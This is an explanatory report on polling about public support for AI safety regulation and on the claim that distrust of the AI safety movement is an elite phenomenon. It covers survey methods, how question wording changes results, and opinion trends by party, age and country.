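# Public support for AI safety measures and elite distrust of the AI safety movement: what the surveys show

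## What does it mean to say that distrust of AI safety is an elite phenomenon?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, pollsters have regularly asked Americans whether they want artificial intelligence slowed down, regulated or left alone. In August 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank that campaigns for caution, published a widely reported poll of 1,001 American voters, whom YouGov had interviewed online between July 18 and 21. In the institute's launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 72% of voters preferred to slow the development of AI and 8% preferred to speed it up. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), 65% thought AI was advancing too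 quickly and only 1% too slowly.

The 72% and 8% figures probably come from two separate questions. The research group AI Impacts lists both in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue it updated until early 2024. After reading brief arguments, 82% of the voters chose going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. On a simpler question about slowing development and deployment, the split was 72% to 12% in favor of slowing down. The AI Policy Institute's own homepage now gives 82% and 8%. The error makes little difference to the argument that followed, because slowing down leads by at least 60 points on either question.

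Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, started that argument in his newsletter. Vox quoted him as writing that the results "appear to show a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", with ordinary people much more cautious about the technology. But YouGov had interviewed only voters, so for elite opinion Clark relied on his impression of the people around him, which was no doubt well informed but was not a measurement. He was also writing about caution towards a technology, not trust in the people who campaign about it, so the claim that distrust of AI safety is an elite phenomenon goes well beyond what he wrote.

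### The movement and what it asks for

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, advocacy groups, funders and commentators who campaign on severe risks from advanced AI, including humans losing control of it. Much of its money and many of its staff have come from effective altruism, a philosophy and community devoted to doing the most good. Clark writes in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy because they literally believe that badly designed or badly managed AI could end the world.

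Most outsiders who know of the movement learned of it through two documents from 2023. The Sentience Institute, a research group that surveys attitudes to AI, describes both in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The first was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed by more than 33,700 people, which asked AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful models for six months. The second was a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, joined the public warnings, as did the physicist Max Tegmark and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the extinction statement.

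AI safety measures are rules that would limit harm from advanced AI, and the movement's demands range from the fairly ordinary to the drastic. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards* reports that 64% of voters supported a package of developer licences, safety evaluations and independent audits, while 13% opposed it. Requiring developers to demonstrate a model's safety before releasing it had 65% support and 11% opposition. About half supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research, and a quarter opposed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further. Clark reports in *Import AI 421* that its researchers have set out the technical tools governments would need to slow or stop AI progress. Its leaders titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who says they distrust "AI safety" may be thinking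 of MIRI or of the auditors, and those two opinions have little in common.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is also part of the AI safety movement. In its launch announcement, it said that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it meant to pressure lawmakers into acting. The poll is still worth considering, since YouGov conducted the interviews, but campaigners chose the questions.

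### Risk, rule, regulator, movement

People can hold separate attitudes to the risk from AI, the rules that would reduce it, the body that would apply those rules, and the movement that asks for them. The August 2023 poll covered the first three. It found that 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and it asked about two rules, the safety requirement and the licensing package. 82% did not trust technology executives to apply such rules. 56% would support a federal agency, and The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports that another 30% were unsure. Neither of AIPI's two announcements reports a question about the movement.

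Support for AI regulation doesn't imply trust in the government to carry it out. In April 2023 Fox News polled 1,004 registered voters by telephone, and 76% said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, according to figures that AI Impacts collected. Asked how much confidence they had in the government's ability to do it properly, 59% answered "not much" or "none at all". Those shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the voters must have both considered federal regulation important and doubted the government's ability to do it properly. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from the United States and Britain and found broad support for regulation in both countries, but little trust in either companies or governments to carry it out alone.

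People can also support a rule while distrusting those who promote it. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the technology industry, told Vox that self-regulation does not work. Her institute wants simple, strict rules and would make companies prove that their systems are not harmful. Yet she was suspicious when OpenAI called for regulation. She pointed out that the company always asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. West was criticising a company rather than campaign groups, but someone could similarly want models tested before release and distrust the campaigners who demand it. A poll that asked only about support for strict rules would not detect that distrust.

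Elites can also take AI risk seriously while having reservations about some safety measures or about the movement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement but argued in 2023 that Americans would be foolish to slow his company down. Clark (2023), who noticed the public's caution, called AI safety "a real issue" in *Import AI 337* and described current methods for controlling and inspecting AI systems as juvenile compared with the systems' abilities. But he hesitated over the more extreme policies and wondered whether AI could be made safer without giving up so much access. He also observed that the more hardline people are about safety, the more comfortable they become with authoritarian measures.

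### Three claims that need separate evidence

The idea that distrust of AI safety is an elite phenomenon contains at least three claims:

1. The public wants AI safety measures more than elites do.
2. The public does not share the distrust that some elites feel towards the AI safety movement.
3. Elite distrust, and not public opinion, holds the measures back.

Clark's remark comes closest to the claim that the public wants the measures more than elites do. To test it, researchers have to ask both groups the same question at about the same time. A poll of voters alone cannot show a gap, however lopsided the answers, because officials or scientists might have answered the same way. If officials and scientists support testing and audits as strongly as voters do, the claim is false for those groups. Results may also differ by measure, since scientists could favour audits more than voters do but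 a pause much less.

To find out whether the public shares the distrust, pollsters have to ask about named people and organisations and let respondents say they have never heard of them. A voter who does not know that the movement exists can neither trust nor distrust it, and it would be odd to count her as a supporter. Answers about rules cannot show whether people trust the movement, as West's case makes plain. The claim that distrust is an elite phenomenon would gain real support if people who knew the movement trusted it, and trusted it more than academics or journalists do.

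Opinion polls can't settle whether elite distrust is what holds the measures back, because that is a claim about causes. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* makes an early, related argument that the public already cares enough and that the harder task is to help the relevant actors believe true things and take good actions. To test whether distrust is the cause, one would look at who opposed particular bills, what reasons they gave, and whether the lawmakers who voted no distrusted the movement or had some other motive. There are many other possible motives. Microsoft's Brad Smith argued against a slowdown on the ground that China would race ahead, and a person can think that while still respecting the movement. A company may simply want to avoid the costs.

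A rival explanation, in which elites hardly figure, is that AI has low salience, meaning that it carries little weight with people when nobody prompts them or when they vote. According to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), fewer than 1% of Americans at that time named AI as the most important political issue. AIPI conceded in its launch announcement that AI was less salient than other topics. If voters favour a rule by five to one but never punish anyone for blocking it, a legislator can ignore them without losing votes, whatever he thinks of the campaigners. Evidence on whether voters reward or punish candidates over AI would help decide between this explanation and the claim that elite distrust is the main obstacle.

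### Who counts as elite

Writers on AI often use the word "elite" but seldom define it. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, for example, contrast "elite dialogues" with public opinion without saying who takes part in the dialogues. The podcaster Robert Wiblin contrasts the people building AI in Silicon Valley with an anxious population outside it. Here, "elites" means officials, academics, journalists and executives with unusual influence over policy or debate.

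These four groups have to be examined separately because they hold different powers and have different interests. Legislators and their staff can pass or block a rule, and they answer to voters. Executives would have to obey the rule and pay for it, so their opposition may be weak evidence of how they regard the movement. Academics have no vote on a bill, but officials ask them whether a danger is real, and some of them compete with safety researchers for money and attention. Journalists decide which warnings reach the public and in what tone. An average over all four groups could show mild distrust even if legislators had none and academics had a lot, which would hide a difference that is decisive for whether a bill passes.

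The AI safety movement has elites of its own, so much of what is called elite distrust is one part of the elite distrusting another. This complicates any contrast between elites and the public. Hinton and Bengio are academics of the highest standing, and the executives who signed the extinction statement run some of the most powerful companies in the industry.

Some surveys use high education, income or occupation as a stand-in for elite status, because a general poll reaches many graduates and almost no senators. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that optimism about AI was associated with having a college education, and also with being young, male and a Democrat. This hints at what graduates think, but tens of millions of Americans have degrees and very few of them influence policy.

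### How pollsters make a poll

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) divides the difficulties of survey research into choosing whom to ask and choosing what to ask them.

Pollsters have traditionally chosen whom to ask by drawing a probability sample. They pick people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so that everyone on it has a known chance of selection. This is slow and expensive, and many of the people picked refuse to take part. A cheaper method is to use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, often for a small reward. YouGov mainly uses this method.

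Neither method produces a sample that matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose graduates make up 35% of adults but 50% of a sample. The pollster then counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. If 60% of the graduates and 80% of the others favour some rule, the raw result is 70% and the weighted result is 73%. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured and has reliable population figures for. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, sex and education, weighting by those three traits won't remove the resulting error.

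The margin of error measures how much a survey result is likely to vary because of who happens to be sampled. For a simple random sample and an answer near 50%, it is about 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For 1,001 people that is 3.1 points, so about 95 in 100 repeated surveys would give a result within 3.1 points of the true figure. AIPI reported 3.3. Published margins are often larger than this formula gives because pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others, which leaves the sample with less information than its size suggests. The design effect is the factor by which this weighting increases the variance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) has a margin of 3.48 points for 1,320 adults, with a design effect of 1.67, where the simple formula would give 2.7. In a later AIPI poll, the AI Policy Institute's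 *AIPI Survey*, the margin is 4.9 points for 1,053 people from web panels, about the same as for a simple random sample of 400.

For an opt-in panel, the stated margin of error depends on the assumption that weighting has removed the differences between people who join panels and people who do not. It also doesn't account for how the choice of question affects the answers. In the August 2023 poll, the same voters answered the two questions about slowing down AI in the same week, and support differed by ten points, three times the stated margin.

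Comparing elites with the public is harder still. A random sample of a thousand Americans will almost certainly include no member of Congress, so researchers must survey officials from separate lists, and they usually get far fewer answers. Both surveys have sampling error. With random samples of 1,000 voters and 100 officials, and support near 50%, a gap of less than about ten points could reasonably be due to chance.

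## How many people support AI safety measures, and how worried are they?

In the second half of 2026, about two in three Americans thought AI was developing too quickly, and about as many thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. These results come from surveys by universities and news organisations, several of them using probability samples, so the majorities do not depend on the AI Policy Institute's questions. The percentages vary widely by topic. More than four in five Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, a third see a high risk of human extinction, and very few want to stop AI altogether.

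### Worry about AI in general

Pollsters get the highest figures when they ask about concern alone. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by random telephone dialling between March 19 and 23. In a separate question, 35% were very or somewhat excited about AI, so at least 15% were both.

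Between June 22 and 28, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults from its probability panel whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. In total, 89% were at least as concerned as they were excited, although the 52% alone looks like much less worry than Quinnipiac found.

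Two polls found more Americans pessimistic than optimistic about AI's effect on society, but only one found a pessimistic majority, partly because the other offered a middle option. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. ABC, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from a probability panel between October 9 and 13. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers 5,119 adults, who could also answer that the effects over the next 20 years would be equally positive and negative, or that they were not sure. Of these adults, 44% chose one of those two answers, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one.

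By contrast, one academic survey, the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), found that more people agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person (45%) than agreed that it would make life worse (35%). The words "in science and technology" may have made people think of research rather than job losses. Even so, 70% expected unintended harmful outcomes, while 52% expected unintended valuable ones.

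Much of the worry about AI concerns privacy, children's safety and jobs rather than losing control of advanced AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, found that voters leaned towards economic disruption rather than AI falling out of human control as the greater worry.

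### Extinction and loss of control

Results vary widely when pollsters ask directly about existential risk from AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30 under the same title as its March release, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Two weeks later, 33% told ABC News that there was a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI.

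Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be concerned about it but would hardly call it a high risk, so Quinnipiac's figure would include her and ABC's would not. Extinction ranked last among the dangers ABC asked about, though a third of the country still saw a high risk of it. By comparison, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without it.

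In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization. The polls asked different questions, so the similar figures don't show that opinion stayed the same.

Americans seem to worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. Between September 16 and 18, 2026, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, drew the same conclusion from his university's September poll. Mandatory testing could in principle guard against both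 dangers, so a voter might support it without sharing the AI safety movement's view of which is worse.

### Regulation in general

Three independent pollsters asked whether the government was doing enough about AI, and got similar results. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI and 13% said it was. In ABC News's poll, two thirds said the federal government was not doing enough and 22% were satisfied. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey of 1,320 adults from a probability panel, 68% said the government had done too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much.

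These questions measure whether people are dissatisfied with the present level of regulation, but not how much more they want. Someone who would be content with a labelling rule gives the same answer as someone who wants to license every large model. Some people who are optimistic about AI are also dissatisfied. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March survey, reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country still said the government had done too little.

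Support is usually lower when pollsters also present the case for light regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults from an opt-in panel, conducted between July 5 and August 1. In it, 59% thought that AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. In a survey of 1,032 adults between February 20 and 23, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*.

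Support for regulation is higher when the question describes it more favorably. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, between May 15 and 18, by telephone or through an online survey sent by text message. Fox asked whether AI rules should give priority to protecting the public interest or to promoting innovation, and 80% chose the public interest while 19% chose innovation. Few people will say they oppose the public interest, so the Rutgers question is the better guide to how many want strict rules. In the same Fox poll, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent.

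When people can answer "unsure", there may be no majority for any view. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium of data on AI, includes a national survey in which 41% of respondents thought federal AI regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. Most of the others were unsure. Respondents had to predict what the government would do as well as judge it, which may explain much of the uncertainty.

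The doubts about the government that Fox News found in 2023 have persisted. In February 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center. In September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked which party would handle AI better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said that neither could do a good job. In ABC News' October poll, 49% trusted neither party. Part of the ten-point difference may be because AP-NORC also let respondents say that they trusted both parties equally, which nearly two in ten did.

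### Particular rules

Of the independent questions, the one in September's Quinnipiac University Poll came closest to one of the movement's own demands, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, adds that over 90% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails. Both ideas are easy to support, and "independent safety standards" doesn't specify who writes the standards, whether they are binding or what happens to a company whose model fails.

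In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Associated Press's own account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Audits, licences or a pause might all serve that goal, and the result doesn't show which of them people would accept. Respondents also rated each priority separately, so they could call human control, economic growth and workers' jobs all very important without choosing between them.

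Pollsters have asked more specific questions about ordinary uses of AI. In the Rutgers University survey, 76% said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said that AI should play no part in hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI-generated images or audio in political advertisements, 45% wanted the federal government to require disclosure, 38% wanted a complete ban and 11% wanted no regulation. Large shares of the public therefore support bans on narrow uses of AI, though these rules would do little about an AI system that escaped human control.

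### Slowing down and stopping

The best-supported finding in this field is that most people think AI is moving too fast, because several pollsters have asked similar questions and got similar results. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel online and by telephone between September 24 and 28. Labow reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. In February, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Fox News (2026) polled 1,005 registered voters between January 23 and 26, using the same methods as in May, and six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly.

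Someone can think that AI is moving too fast without wanting a law to slow it. In a CBS News poll, most Americans wanted to slow AI development down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. The question didn't specify how to slow it, and many of the same people would be satisfied if companies slowed down voluntarily. When the AI Policy Institute asked about an enforced pause in 2023, about half of respondents were in favour, which is clearly less support than the questions about pace found.

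Blocking new data centers is the only concrete limit on AI that most Americans support. In ABC News' October poll, 66% opposed new data centers in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. NDTV reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in June 2026 to pause construction until Congress passed protections against AI's dangers.

Opposition to a local data center doesn't necessarily indicate support for AI safety. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the poll offered only those three reasons, so it can't show how many opponents also objected to AI itself.

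The table sets out how the answers change with the subject of the question.

| Subject | Poll, 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| General worry | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 80% very or somewhat concerned |
| General worry, weighed against excitement | Pew Research Center, June | 52% more concerned than excited |
| Human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% concerned about a threat |
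| Human extinction | ABC News, October | 33% see a high risk |
| Present level of regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 68% say too little |
| Strict or minimal regulation | Rutgers University, July–August | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Independent safety standards | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 86% support |
| Pace of development | Labow, September | 64% too quickly |
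| New data centers nationwide | ABC News, October | 66% oppose |
| Stopping AI completely | CBS News, September | very few in favour |

### What has changed since 2022

Americans became more worried about AI in the months after ChatGPT's release, and the level of worry has barely changed since. In December 2022, 38% told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew has kept the same wording since then, and the share was 52% in August 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The differences since August 2023 are within sampling error. Pew's 2021 figure of 37% comes from a differently worded question, so it isn't directly comparable.

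Some specific fears have grown more recently. In the same Pew series, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose faster in Quinnipiac University polls, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, with the sharpest change among young adults.

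It is harder to tell whether demand for regulation has risen. The share of people telling Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough rose from 69% to 74% in those eleven months. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier poll had a similar margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.7 points, which the five-point rise only just exceeds.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has better evidence on this, because it interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. The share who said the government had done too little rose by 2.5 points between the two full samples (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2). Among the people interviewed twice, it rose by 3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1). Both intervals include zero, so opinion may not have moved at all. Over the same four months, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, far too large a change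 to be explained by chance.

### Party, age and use of AI

Most Democrats and most Republicans want AI regulated, and the gap between them depends on whether the question asks people to judge the government in power. When the Rutgers University survey asked about strict regulation in the abstract, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported it. In the Vanderbilt poll, support was five points higher among Republicans, but the poll had about a thousand respondents, so the difference could easily be chance. But when ABC News asked whether the federal government was doing enough, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was not.

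Donald Trump's return to office probably explains much of that larger gap. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 54% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, the figures were 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. These opposite shifts suggest that people's answers depended more on who held power than on AI itself.

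Some differences between the parties remain on questions that don't involve the government. In Labow's account of the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and ABC found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But in YouGov's survey in May and June 2026, the parties were only five points apart on the pace of AI development, at 71% and 66%. AI is still less partisan than most issues. In its February and March survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though it was still 65 points.

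Young adults use AI more than older adults do, but view it less favorably. Pew Research Center found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. However, young adults are not consistently more supportive of regulation. In the May poll by Fox News, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of the youngest group said that the government had done too little, compared with 70% of the oldest. That four-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because the survey included only 213 people under 30 and the margin of error for that group, after accounting for weighting, is almost nine points.

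Heavy users of AI are much more hopeful about it than non-users, but most of them still want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% expected a negative one. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. The two groups differed much less on regulation, with 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users saying the government had done too little.

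In the Quinnipiac University Poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Self-reported knowledge is a poor measure of what people actually know, however. In the Rutgers University survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they judged only 49% of twelve factual statements correctly, compared with 48% for respondents overall.

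### China, medicine and the wish to keep AI

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would let China overtake the United States, and many Americans partly agree. In a September CBS News poll, most respondents thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive and had to do so faster than China. Most also wanted to slow development down. These goals conflict unless China slows down too, and CBS did not ask respondents to choose between them.

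Voters tend to favour caution over speed in AI development when pollsters make them choose. In Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The result was closer in Napolitan News Service's (2026) online survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted on March 9 and 10. In that survey, 43% thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% thought strict regulation was, because it might let China take the lead, and 23% were not sure. The Napolitan question is a better test of support for AI safety measures because it specifies that caution would mean strict government regulation, while Fox's mentions only a "careful" approach.

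Countries could agree to slow AI development together, but Americans are divided on international cooperation. In a Fox News poll in May, 51% of voters said the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49% said it should act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. A treaty would therefore start with much less support than domestic safety standards.

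People are most optimistic about AI in medical research. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February and March survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, and 16% expected a negative one. Of the 13 areas covered in the centre's two surveys, this was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists. People are less enthusiastic about AI in patient care. Quinnipiac University Poll's respondents were almost evenly split on health care, with 45% expecting AI to do more harm than good and 43% expecting the reverse. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% would want both the tool and a human.

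People are also less negative about their own experience of AI than about its effect on the country. In a Fox News poll in January, 26% of voters said AI had helped them personally, 20% said it had harmed them and 53% said it had made little difference. In ABC News' October poll, 50% said AI was good for them, while 42% said it was good for society. People who find AI useful would lose something if it were banned, which helps explain why so few want to stop it completely.

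### Other countries

The British results resemble the American ones, as the review by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues showed. In Australia, support for strict rules has grown, according to repeated surveys for a campaign by the philanthropic foundation Minderoo. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that the most popular option was a balanced approach that keeps people safe and still allows innovation. When respondents had to choose between minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict ones, more than in the previous survey, though that figure evidently includes many who would have preferred something in between. The campaign wants stronger rules, so its figures call for some caution, but it did publish the less favourable result as well.

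Many continental Europeans are undecided about AI's merits. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* discusses a nine-country survey in which between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers on the subject. They wanted rules but not bans, much as Americans do.

In Southeast Asia, trust in one's own government to regulate AI is far above the global average of 54%, at 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, according to Stanford HAI's report. The report draws on Ipsos' yearly international survey, whose list of countries has changed over time, so yearly changes in the global average may only reflect which countries took part. The report also cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United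 States and 27% for China.

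## How far can these majorities be relied on?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulated, regardless of who funds the poll. But the size of the majority depends on the question, and people who support a rule in a survey may have thought about it only briefly and may never base a vote on it.

### Polls by campaigners

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for the rules it polls on, so its questions deserve a close look. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) give the full wording of a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. The institute recruited them from opt-in panels and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points.

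Bare statements produced the largest majorities. Of these voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Another statement, with 84% agreement, combined the claims that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Voters who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it could not express that view.

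Support was lower in the eight questions that gave arguments from both supporters and critics. It ranged from 55% for shared international safety standards to 71% for a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. Only 59% supported testing by government experts. Voters may support mandatory testing more than they support having the government do it, although the question about the bill also mentioned stopping "bad actors", which probably raised support for it.

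In the AI Policy Institute's headline result, 78% of respondents chose "regulatory guardrails" and 8% chose "no regulation" when asked to pick between the two. Under the guardrails, companies would have to prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control. Under no regulation, "all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users of AI models". *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the survey, describes the central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but this one doesn't mention cost, delay or foreign competition. It is hard to see why anyone without strong views would choose no regulation.

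When another question did mention the case for helping American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, 69% wanted the government to focus more on safety review and 19% more on opportunity. That majority is smaller than in the headline result but still large. The institute concedes on its summary page, also called *The AI Safety Majority*, that the size of the majority "depends on the question".

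Independent pollsters got similar or higher figures on the nearest equivalent questions. In the institute's survey, 56% were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, and Pew Research Center got 52% on its own version of the question in the same month. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults and found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one. A lower share of voters in the institute's survey, 65%, chose required government review, probably because they could choose voluntary review instead, as 22% did.

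The AI Policy Institute also cites a check from 2023, when it paid YouGov to put some of its questions to a different panel and got similar results. This is decent evidence that the institute's panel is no worse than YouGov's. It can't show whether the wording of the questions skewed the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

### The same ban with two different alternatives

The June survey also shows how much an answer depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between two policies in each of three questions about data centers in their own community.

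| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers, or allow them with no AI-specific rules | 57% ban, 21% allow | 22% |
| Ban data centers, or allow them with AI guardrails | 38% ban, 47% allow | 15% |
| Allow them with no AI-specific rules, or with AI guardrails | 6% no rules, 73% guardrails | 20% |

Support for the ban falls by 19 points when the alternative includes guardrails, even though the ban is worded identically each time. A voter who prefers guardrails to a ban, but a ban to no rules, could switch in this way without being confused. Nothing in the toplines indicates that the questions went to different people, so at least 19 in every 100 voters probably dropped the ban once guardrails were an option.

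The AI Policy Institute drew a stronger conclusion in its press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), claiming that opposition depends less on the data centers themselves than on whether they come with rules. But 38% of respondents would ban data centers even with guardrails, twice the 19-point shift. The institute also claimed majority support for the regulated version, but only 47% chose it.

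The guardrails in the question included safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers, so it is unclear which of them persuaded people. A town council could not offer most of them. The demonstration is still useful, because a pollster could accurately have published either "57% would ban data centers" or "voters prefer allowing data centers, 47% to 38%".

### Do people really hold these opinions?

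A more basic problem is that people may answer poll questions on which they have no real opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in 1964, using answers from the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed their answers between interviews in no particular direction. Converse concluded that a minority had a stable opinion and that most others were answering more or less at random, because an interviewer had asked. These answers became known as non-attitudes. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, later replied that vague questions could produce the same instability among people with real opinions.

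People are likely to answer survey questions about AI regulation without holding a real opinion, since most have never had to think about it. After polling Americans in 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities warned that such questions might produce "pseudo-opinions".

Random answers don't create large majorities. If people without an opinion split evenly between two options, half of them choose the less popular one. Only 8% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey chose no regulation, so at most 16% can have picked between the two options at random.

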